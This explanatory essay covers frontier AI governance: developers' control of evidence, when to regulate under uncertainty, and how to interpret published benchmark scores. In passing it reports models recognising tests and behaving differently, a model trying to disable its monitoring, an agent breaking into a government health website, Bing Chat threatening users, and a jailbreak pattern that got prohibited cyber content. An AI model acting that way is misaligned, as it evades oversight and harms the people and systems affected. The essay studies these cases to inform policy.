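# Making AI Governance Decisions on Evidence Held by a Few Companies

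## Who holds the evidence about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that run on them. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Several governments are now writing rules for developers, the companies that train these models, and are relying mostly on evidence the developers themselves produced.

The term "frontier AI" is loosely defined. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate for frontier AI, which it described as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". It gave no threshold for deciding which companies or models count, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). By contrast, New York's RAISE Act covers frontier developers with more than $500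 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

### Three decisions and the facts behind them

A governance decision is a choice by a public authority that changes what a developer or a user of its models must or must not do. The common forms today are conditions on release, duties to report and limits on use, and each requires different knowledge.

A release condition is a step that must happen before a model reaches the public. The United States has a mild one. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for classified benchmarking and up to 30 days of government access before a release. Skadden's briefing *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September,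 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers as an open question.

To apply a condition like this, officials need to know what a model can do, how it behaves when somebody tries to misuse it, and whether its safeguards hold. At that point, the model may exist only on the developer's computers. For now, developers mostly make the decision themselves. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reported on 30 November that the heads of both companies, while asking for tighter rules, pointed to their own voluntary decisions to pause the testing and release of certain models.

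From 1 January 2027, New York will require large developers to report a critical safety incident to the authorities within 72 hours. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days. The right deadline depends on how fast such incidents spread, how long developers take to notice them, and what officials could usefully do with an early report on an incident that is not yet fully understood. Few people outside the companies have seen enough incidents to judge, but the required reports can help officials learn. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats SB 53 largely as a way to generate evidence. Because developers hold much of the technical expertise, the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies power to check their claims.

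A limit on use restricts how an otherwise lawful model may be offered or used. In October 2026, New York's governor signed a chatbot law for minors that takes effect in June 2027. The Paypers reports that it restricts deceptive human-like interaction, manipulative or sycophantic replies (ones that flatter the user or simply agree), and encouragement of suicide or disordered eating. For a law like this, lawmakers need to know how many minors talk to chatbots in this way, what the chatbots reply, and which design choices make the replies worse, while the model's capability hardly matters.

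Some of that evidence is public. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), produced by 40 experts and published in July, cites documented cases of serious harm from the use of chatbots for mental health, and studies that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. But the rate among teenagers at home may be different, and the records that would show it are chat logs.

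### The evidence, by who can produce it

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards at release. The decisions above draw on much more evidence than these two sources, though arguments about AI evidence often consider only them.

| Evidence | Who can produce it | What the developer alone has |
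|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | Anyone with access to the model | Knowledge of whether the answers were in the training data |
| Internal tests | The developer, and anyone it lets in | Unpublished results, and results on unreleased models |
| Training records | The developer | Nearly everything, unless it releases the data |
| Usage data | The developer, for models it hosts; users, for their own chats | The full logs |
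| Incident reports | Victims, journalists, researchers, the developer | The record of what the model did, and near misses |
| Field studies | Economists, clinicians, statistical offices | Little |
| Forecasts | Anyone | An early look at unreleased models |

For closed models, only developers hold internal tests, training records and full usage logs. Outsiders can produce the rest of the evidence, though it is often incomplete.

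Public benchmarks are standardised sets of tasks that let researchers compare models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best models' scores rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%, according to the United Nations panel. Anyone who can query a model can repeat such a test. But models sometimes memorise published answers during training, which makes their scores a poor guide to how they would do on new questions, and only the developer can search the training data to check. Test-makers increasingly keep their questions private for this reason. Many benchmarks have also become too easy to distinguish a very capable model from a better one.

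Internal tests avoid some of these problems, because a developer can test a model before release and examine its internal activity as it runs. The United Nations panel gives the example of a classifier, a small program that uses this activity to predict whether the model is being honest. Outside evaluators of closed models cannot run one unless the developer gives them access to that activity. Such access is increasingly needed because some models can now recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. The panel also found that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models. They also set the risk thresholds for holding a model back, and no standard procedure or outside body verifies those thresholds.

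Access to training records depends on how openly a model is released. According to the panel's comparison of degrees of openness, developers of proprietary models make "nothing substantial" open. Developers of open-weight models publish the finished model, which others can adapt but not reproduce. Only open-source releases in the fuller sense include components such as training data, and a fully open development process is rare.

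Usage data has had less attention than it deserves. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, argued that policymakers were regulating AI without knowing what people did with it. Researchers can collect data on much of what people do on social media because it is public, but people use chatbots in private, so only the company has the logs and outsiders have to rely on anecdotes. The report's best example is Google's decision to stop its Gemini chatbot from answering any election questions, after researchers found that leading chatbots often gave wrong information about US voting. Without figures on how many people asked such questions, and what they asked, nobody outside Google could tell whether the decision did more to prevent misinformation than to block useful answers.

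The gap has narrowed a little since Nicholas wrote in 2024. The United Nations panel lists anonymised, aggregated usage patterns from developers among the available ways of monitoring models after release, although companies still have no common standard for producing them. Even full disclosure would leave two limits. The first is that logs lack context. Nicholas notes that a request for help with an email chasing an unpaid debt may come from a swindler or from someone whose acquaintance owes them money. The second is that developers can't see how people use open models downloaded to their own machines, so they have no logs of that use for a regulator to demand.

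Victims of AI incidents often hold part of the evidence. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both maintain databases of AI incidents independently of developers. But victims seldom see what caused the damage. In 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that acts through software tools with little supervision, infiltrated an Australian government health website. The government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. Its review, which Piper Alderman summarises, recommended considering mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines, and protections for those who report near misses. Near misses are harder to learn about because they have no victims to report them.

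Field studies depend least on developers. Researchers have found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show effects near zero. The United Nations panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the US figure covers only young workers, so part of the gap could come from differences in which workers each study counted. Field studies are also concentrated in rich, English-speaking settings and tend to cover large firms and formal jobs, so governments elsewhere may have no studies of their own labour markets.

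### What governments see

Information asymmetry means that a developer knows far more about its systems than those who must govern them. The United Nations panel puts it first among the obstacles to assessing AI. The panel found that some disclosures are compulsory, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Without rigorous independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

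This is an expert judgement, and the panel does not quantify it. The panel cites the International AI Safety Report of 2026, whose first author, Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the panel, so the two documents should not count as independent confirmations. But the laws described above do fit the finding, since they mostly require developers to publish their own safety frameworks and report their own incidents. At the US federal level even these steps are largely voluntary, and the bills in Congress that would require audits and tests before deployment had not become law by late November 2026, according to Tam, in *United States*.

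The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, analyses the results and shares the data with the public, as Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes. A regulator can likewise test an AI model once it is on sale, but it cannot buy the pre-release version, the training records or the logs. Even when a government does obtain evidence, the public may not see it. The US testing centre, recently renamed from CAISI to CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research.

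Few companies are involved. In 2025, private firms produced 91% of notable AI models, according to the United Nations panel's report. Institutions based in the United States produced 59 of these models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters (large groups of chips that train and run models), China 15% and everyone else 10%. The panel took the model counts from Stanford University's AI Index and the computing shares from a study by Pilz and colleagues.

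These figures probably understate how concentrated the evidence is. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", and the panel says that only a handful of actors have trained frontier models at all. The computing shares leave out any cluster that its owner has kept quiet. They matter here because an outsider who doubts a developer's account of how a model came to behave as it does could, in principle, train a similar model and see. Hardly anyone has the computing power to do so. Geography matters too, since most governments are trying to regulate companies whose records and staff are in another country. (The panel also lists regulatory capture, the steering of public rules towards the interests of the regulated, among the risks of this concentration.)

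### Which disagreements more data would settle

If a legislator obtained everything in the right-hand column of the table, some arguments about frontier AI would end, but others would continue much as before.

The disputes that data can settle are those over what was measured. One side might say that a model's 95% on a science benchmark reflects reasoning, and the other that the answers were in its training data. Testing the model on new, unpublished questions would resolve much of the dispute, and searching the training data would resolve most of what remained. But the data has to suit the question. If the worry is that a model behaves well because it recognises a test, running the same test another thousand times would add almost no evidence, and the investigator needs data on the model's internal activity or its behaviour in ordinary use.

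Data can narrow disputes over what will follow, but it rarely settles them in advance. The United Nations panel cites one study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At those rates, a system limited to one-hour tasks would be followed two years later by one that can manage 64-hour tasks if the length doubles every four months, or about 11-hour tasks if it doubles every seven. Better measurement could tighten the estimate of the rate, but it could not show that the trend will continue. Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy are similarly hard to settle because, according to the panel, forecasters assume different rates of adoption and different amounts of new work. It will become clear over time which assumptions were right, but possibly too late to be of use, a problem that the panel and others call the evidence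 dilemma.

Other disputes are about which risks are acceptable. The United Nations panel notes, for example, that a total ban on chatbots for minors would conflict with useful applications in education and health care. If developers opened their logs and everyone agreed on how many children got help with schoolwork and how many got a dangerous reply in a crisis, that would rule out some positions, in particular those that assume one of the two groups is tiny. But more data cannot settle how many children must be helped to outweigh one who gets a dangerous reply, and a developer's engineers have no better claim to answer that than a parent does.

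Real decisions mix the three. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that in November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency proposed letting state officials halt a model at once if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe was close or that people might well lose control of the model. The proposal is not binding and would need legislation. An official using this power would have to establish what the model had done, mostly from the developer's records, and then judge what it was likely to do next. The developer knows more than others about that second question but may still be wrong. The official would also have to decide how large a chance of catastrophe justifies switching off a service that people rely on, and could not find the answer in the developer's records.

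## Deciding how much evidence is enough to act

A government that restricts frontier AI on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary rules, but if it waits for stronger evidence, it may be too late to prevent harm. The International AI Safety Report calls this the evidence dilemma, a term that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) adopted in its advice to the state. The dilemma is harder to resolve for AI than for most technologies because its capabilities sometimes improve suddenly, which could leave little time between the first clear evidence of a danger and the harm.

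People in this debate disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a developer. Hardly anyone argues against using evidence, but "evidence-based AI policy" has become the slogan of those who think a government needs a lot of it.

### The case for a high bar

The best-known fight over this question concerned SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and created a state board to oversee them. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Mozilla and eight Democrats from California's delegation in Congress among the opponents.

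Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected in a letter to Wiener that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or producing weapons, whereas misinformation and discrimination were already doing harm (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She added that the bill would attach liability to guidance that did not exist, because nobody had yet written the standardised evaluations a developer would need to confirm that a model could cause a "critical harm". She also expected developers to stop releasing open models if they were liable for what others did with them. Eight days later, she and other House members urged Newsom to veto the bill, which they said offered "very little public safety benefit" (GovTech, *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*).

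Lofgren asked for scientific evidence of catastrophic harm but held her own claim of economic harm to a lower standard. That claim was a prediction supported by one example, Meta's decision to keep some models out of Europe. Her point about missing evaluations is stronger, because even if the danger were real, a duty to test for it would achieve little if nobody knew how to run the test.

Newsom's veto is harder to classify. Newsom wrote in the most quoted line of *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, so a small specialised model could be just as dangerous and escape regulation, while a large one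 would face strict standards even when it performed basic functions. That objection would hold even if the evidence of catastrophic risk were overwhelming. Lofgren welcomed the veto in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) and restated her more demanding principle that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data".

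Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the most careful case for requiring strong evidence before acting in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They examine estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and ask how a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic. Forecasters can't count past cases, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, because no past events resemble losing control of a superintelligent AI. They also have no theory of AI development comparable to what astronomers use to work out the risk of a large asteroid strike, which draws on physics and the frequency of small strikes. They must therefore rely on personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between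 0.25% and 12%. The median among specialist forecasters was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart of results.

A government cannot get reliable estimates of rare risks just by picking the forecasters with the best record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and a second who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet telling the two apart by their average scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

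Their conclusion is partly about legitimacy. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government banned open models because of an estimated 10% chance of extinction, it would have to explain to the people who lost access to the models where the 10% came from, and on this argument it could not.

This criticism applies much more strongly to estimates of extinction risk than to the harms in SB 1047, but it would be too strong to say that most extinction estimates can't be defended against it.

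Cyberattacks have a long record, and AI agents now have a short one that includes the intrusion into an Australian government health website. Anyone estimating how often agents will break into systems therefore has data to start from. A reader's comment beneath the essay also points out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's other claim, that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary. The essay's answer is that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. That political principle is defensible, but it does not follow from anything about forecasting.

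### The reply that a high bar causes neglect

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) starts from the premise that the existing evidence is a skewed sample of AI's risks. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, and Microsoft never published a report on why. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, so developers can train a model to stop making openly hostile remarks about a group while subtler associations persist. Harms without precedent leave no record. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. The research community also skews the evidence because it is demographically narrow, values performance over users' rights, and gets much of its funding from the industry it studies.

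From this they infer that a government which acts only on strong existing evidence will neglect whatever is new, hard to measure or hidden by a company. The inference is sound, but it shows only that the absence of a study is weak evidence of safety, not that any particular hidden danger exists. Some of the evidence is also skewed towards overstating risk. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people who already worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it.

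Another premise is that industries have often called for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues ask the reader to guess the sources of three quotations, which come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and House members' 2024 letter to Newsom. They also report that a prominent 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the for-profit affiliations of five of its seventeen authors.

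This is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but an interested party can still be right to ask. The comparison also fits some people better than others. Casper and colleagues group Newsom with Lofgren as objecting to risks that nobody had observed, which describes Lofgren's letter well but Newsom's message much less well.

Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Ignorance about a risk can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a labelling rule sooner, because the rule produces the missing information. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures for AI, from registering models to reporting incidents.

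This gives them an answer to Newsom on thresholds. A misplaced cost threshold does real damage if it triggers a ban, but if it triggers only a duty to register, the result is that some company registers unnecessarily. They call that downside "practically negligible", which is plausible for registration but is their judgement, not an estimate. Independent risk assessments, which they also list, would cost considerably more. The argument does not settle whether Newsom was right to veto SB 1047, since the bill combined process duties with liability and a duty to be able to shut models down.

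### Testing the tobacco and fossil-fuel comparisons

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues tell both histories in detail. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later, after the companies lobbied, the first federal rule required a single line on the packet saying smoking "may be hazardous". Much of the internal evidence became public only through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

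In the oil companies' case, the key evidence was predictions. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, linked rising carbon dioxide to warmer oceans, melting ice caps and higher seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled future warming with an accuracy that Bommasani and colleagues put at 63% to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

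Tobacco is a weaker guide than climate change to how much evidence a government should demand. By 1964 the evidence on tobacco was strong, public and largely independent of the companies, and it would have met almost any standard that Newsom or Lofgren had in mind. Governments still failed to act on it forcefully. The case therefore supports the claim that industries manufacture doubt, but it is little help in deciding whether to act when the evidence is thin. Climate change is a closer match to AI because the useful evidence consisted of models of a harm that had mostly not yet happened. But the companies' private findings on climate agreed with projections that academics were making independently, and outsiders who doubt a developer's account of an unreleased AI model often have no such projections to check it against.

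The incentives differ too. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to attribute tobacco companies' motives to AI developers, many of which publish safety frameworks and acknowledge a need for transparency. Tobacco companies never advertised the dangers of cigarettes, but an AI developer may gain from a reputation for building something formidable, so a regulator has to allow for exaggeration as well as concealment. AI also offers larger benefits than cigarettes, so an unnecessary restriction would do more harm.

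Other differences make the AI case more urgent. Smokers can quit, but nobody can opt out of a widely deployed model's effects on society. A country can regulate its own cigarette market reasonably well, but it has less control over software, which crosses borders. The United States took nearly a decade to require seat belts in new cars after Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, and Bommasani and colleagues doubt that governments will have anywhere near that long to act on AI.

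Tobacco and climate are also a biased sample, because both are famous for warnings that proved right. A fair test would include cases in which governments acted on a feared harm and later changed their minds. The objections to precaution below include some of these cases.

### Counting more than observed harm

Bommasani and colleagues take a position between the two camps, which depends largely on what counts as evidence. In medicine, evidence-based policy often prioritises randomised trials. AI has no comparable tradition of testing, so they also accept historical comparisons, modelling, simulation, and adversarial testing, in which researchers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive damage.

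A wider range of evidence still has to meet a standard. A simulation is credible to the extent that other people can examine its assumptions and compare its output with something real. By that standard, a documented test in which a model tried to disable its monitoring is evidence about the model's tendencies, though weaker evidence about what it would do outside the test. A probability of extinction fails the standard if the forecaster doesn't explain how they reached it. The middle position agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on that point.

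Bommasani and colleagues also advise policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people could already do with, say, a search engine. Both supporters and opponents of new regulation can use this idea. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants no new kind of regulation until the marginal risks of AI are understood. Research on marginal risk makes the evidence more precise, but requiring that understanding before regulating sets another high standard of proof, one that only the developers may have the data to meet.

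The other half of the middle position is that policy should produce evidence as well as use it, through disclosure, outside testing and reports of harm. Casper and colleagues propose process regulation that is close to this, although they sharply criticized the 2024 article, whose first author was Rishi Bommasani. They found its four milestones, which included a taxonomy of risks and a blueprint of policy responses, too vague to tell when they had been met. The article also proposed that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence, which implies that less committal policy could meet a lower one. Such a sliding scale has broad support, and even Lofgren endorsed SB 1047's protections for whistleblowers.

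Events after the veto strengthen the case for gathering evidence early. According to Bommasani and colleagues, within nine months OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that they were needed, and Google had reported that a model had passed its early warning level for cyberattacks. The "little scientific evidence" of August 2024 had grown by the following June. All three findings came from the developers, which had chosen to look for these risks and publish what they found.

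The middle position offers no number or other way to decide where on the scale a given measure belongs. A legislator who is advised to adopt "carefully tailored" policy still doesn't know whether a 5% chance of a serious harm justifies a rule that costs $2 billion.

### Precaution and its risks

One approach to deciding when to act is the precautionary principle, which holds that where an activity threatens serious or irreversible harm, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protective measures. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, limits the principle to cost-effective measures. Stronger versions require whoever introduces a technology to prove it is safe.

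The main objection to precaution is that it has risks too. Holding back a model may prevent an attack, but it may also hold back a medicine or a tool that would have found the flaw an attacker uses. Taken literally, the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids both the model and the restriction, because nobody can prove that either is safe.

Kapoor and Narayanan give historical examples in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute). The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and proposed compulsory back doors, arguing that encryption would help criminals. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. Programs that automatically search software for vulnerabilities have been better than any unaided human for years. Attackers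 could get these programs freely, but so could defenders, who also had better access to their own systems and came to rely on the programs.

For AI, the two authors expect restrictions on release to delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most, because openly available models soon catch up with the best closed ones. Delaying it longer would require increasingly intrusive controls. They would focus on resilience instead, by defending hospitals and power grids better and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI. The two authors still accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they ask for a stronger justification when a rule restricts people who did not cause the harm, has milder alternatives, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

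These examples are selective too, since the fear about encryption turned out to be exaggerated. The authors concede that the early internet's worms did great damage and that government action could plausibly have reduced it. A few months can also matter a lot if defenders use them. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by the same authors published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, made reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right, which brings them close to the people they disagree with.

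### A threshold for acting now

If both action and inaction carry risks, a decision-maker has to compare them. The simplest comparison needs four quantities: the cost of a measure (C), the harm it is meant to prevent (L), the probability that the harm will occur without the measure (p), and the share of the harm the measure would avert (r).

Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the government pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − r)L, the part that the measure fails to prevent. Acting is better when C + p(1 − r)L is smaller than pL, which simplifies to:

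p > C/(rL)

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and would avert half of a $100 billion harm. The government should act if it puts the probability of the harm above a threshold of 2/(0.5 × 100), or 4%. At 6%, it should act even though it thinks the harm is very unlikely, because it expects to avert $3 billion of harm at a cost of $2 billion.

Most of the arguments above concern one of these four quantities. Lofgren's letter implies that p is unproven, that r is small because the tests do not exist, and that C is large because open models would disappear. Newsom's complaint about small models implies that r is lower than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone knows p when the harm is extinction. Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence understates p, and that C is close to zero for process regulation. So people who agree on how dangerous a model is can still disagree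 about the rule.

Figures from the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, illustrate the threshold. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the review estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of global GDP a year, while inaction could cost between 5% and 20%. If the cuts averted all of the loss, they would be worth making when the loss was more than 20% likely for the low estimate of damage, or more than 5% likely for the high one.

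The threshold comes from comparing acting with doing nothing, but governments can often also wait for better evidence. Suppose that in the invented case a free study will establish for certain whether the harm is coming. The government would then adopt the safeguard only if it is, which has a 6% chance, and would otherwise save the $2 billion. If the delay caused no losses, waiting would be worth 6% of $48 billion, or $2.88 billion, compared with $1 billion for acting now.

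Delay usually reduces the harm a safeguard can avert, because some of that harm will have happened or become unpreventable by the time the study is finished. If delay reduces the avertable harm by 40%, the late safeguard averts $30 billion instead of $50 billion. Waiting is then worth 6% of $28 billion, or $1.68 billion, which is still better than acting now. If the reduction is 70%, waiting is worth only $0.78 billion, and the government should act now. The two choices are equal when the reduction is about 63%. The table gives the same calculation for other probabilities, in billions of dollars.

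| Probability of the harm | Acting now | Waiting, if delay forfeits 40% | Waiting, if delay forfeits 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −0.50 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| 6% | 1.00 | 1.68 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 3.00 | 2.80 | 1.30 |
| 20% | 8.00 | 5.60 | 2.60 |

The more likely the harm, the less a government can delay before waiting becomes worse than acting now. At a 10% probability of harm, the break-even point falls to a loss of 36% of the avertable harm, and at 20% it falls to 16%. At 3%, which is below the threshold, acting now loses money and waiting for the study is clearly better. "We need more evidence" can therefore be sound advice or a serious mistake, depending on how quickly delay reduces the harm that can be prevented, which people who say it seldom estimate.

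Real studies are neither free nor conclusive. Suppose a study never raises a false alarm but sometimes misses a real danger. With a 6% probability of danger and a 40% loss from delay, waiting remains the better choice only if the study detects at least 60% of real dangers. It might fall short of that if the model can recognise the test and behave well during it.

A government can also adopt the safeguard now and study the risk at the same time. If it could recover half the cost by repealing the safeguard once the study found no problem, the expected gain would be $1.94 billion, more than from either waiting or a permanent rule. This is a reason to write triggers for revision into a rule from the start.

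### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula takes a single p, but experts may disagree about its value. Suppose one adviser puts the probability in the invented case at 12% and another at 0.12%, a hundredfold gap like the one in the 2022 tournament. The threshold is 4%, so the first would advise acting and the second would advise against it. Averaging their estimates does not settle the matter, because the ordinary average is about 6%, above the threshold, while the geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for combining such estimates, is 1.2%, below it. Sometimes a cheaper measure avoids the dispute. One that cost $10 million and averted a tenth of the harm would have a threshold of 0.1%, so both advisers could support it. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend in calling for policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates.

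Even a single adviser may struggle to define p, which should be the probability of harm without the new rule but with everything developers would do anyway. That baseline is easy to define for an asteroid. It is harder for AI because, as another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed, companies make their systems more controllable as part of building a useful product, so nobody can observe or clearly imagine AI without any safety work.

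Irreversible harm raises a different problem. If L rises from $100 billion to $100 trillion, the threshold in the invented case falls from 4% to 0.004%. Some people would put no upper limit on L for human extinction, and then any probability above zero justifies almost any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God rational. One response is to limit what a government will spend on a risk whose probability it cannot justify. Another is to give extra weight to keeping options open, since a country can't undo a catastrophe the way it can repeal a rule. However, a rule's effects can also be hard to reverse if companies have left or researchers have abandoned a line of work before the repeal. Both responses are reasonable, but each requires a value judgment that the formula does not provide.

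The calculation also adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. The $2 billion might fall on developers, on small firms that rely on open models, or on patients waiting for a treatment. The $100 billion might fall on people in another country who had no say in the decision. A rule can easily pass the test and still be unfair, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government owes a fuller explanation when the losses are uneven. Who pays also matters in practice because, for a frontier model, the people with the best information about p and r usually work for the company that would have to pay C.

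## Judging the test results that developers publish

Much of what those employees know reaches a government only as a score in a system card or a launch announcement. Many choices go into a score, and a reader who doesn't know them can badly misjudge a model even if every published figure is accurate. An adviser who has to rely on a score should be able to answer five questions about it:

- What did the developer test, and what claim is the result supposed to support?
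- Which tools did the model have, and how much effort could it spend?
- Who scored the answers, and by what rule?
- Does the result predict what happens when people use the model?
- Which results did the developer leave out?

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists what an evaluation report should contain. The list covers the first four fairly well but has no entry for tests that were run but not published.

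### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The gap comes from the harness, the software around a model that feeds it the task and manages its tools and memory. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models. In that harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses two features OpenAI designed for its models. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and the second condenses long sessions so the model can reuse earlier work.

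| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings. At high effort, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%. With the standard harness, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. That result is hard to explain and is a reason not to read much into small differences elsewhere in the table.

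OpenAI used the 99.9% in its launch announcement, and news outlets widely compared it with 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the 7.8% came from the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, where TNW says it made the mistake of comparing the two scores in its own launch coverage. On the standard harness, the new model scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol would also have scored higher with the extra features, as OpenAI had argued two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

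Which score an official should use depends on the decision. Comparing models, over time or between developers, requires keeping everything except the model the same, so 62.7% is the better figure. The 99.9% figure is better for judging what a capable user could get out of the model, because that test should include the best tools such a user would have. Rules about dangerous capabilities mostly depend on what a capable user could do, so a low score from a bare harness is poor grounds for reassurance. Neither figure is much of a guide to whether Astra could, say, attack a power grid, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize does not claim that they capture the complexity of the real world.

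The amount of effort a model can spend on a test can affect its performance as much as the tools it is given. OpenAI's playbook cites a UK government test of simulated cyberattacks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The cost of a success can also be more informative than the success rate. Even if a model breaks into a network in only one attempt out of 50, an attacker paying $40 per attempt would spend about $2,000 per break-in.

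How much a safeguard test shows depends on how hard the attacker tried. If a developer's filters stop simple malicious requests, that doesn't show they would stop more sophisticated attacks. UK government experts who tried harder found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited cyber content across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied.

A developer gains from a high score in a launch announcement but may gain from a low one in a risk assessment, where crossing a threshold brings extra duties. Officials can compare the two documents. If the developer used a generous harness and a large budget for the launch figure but a bare harness and a small budget for the risk assessment, it should have to explain why.

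### The scorer and the scoring rule

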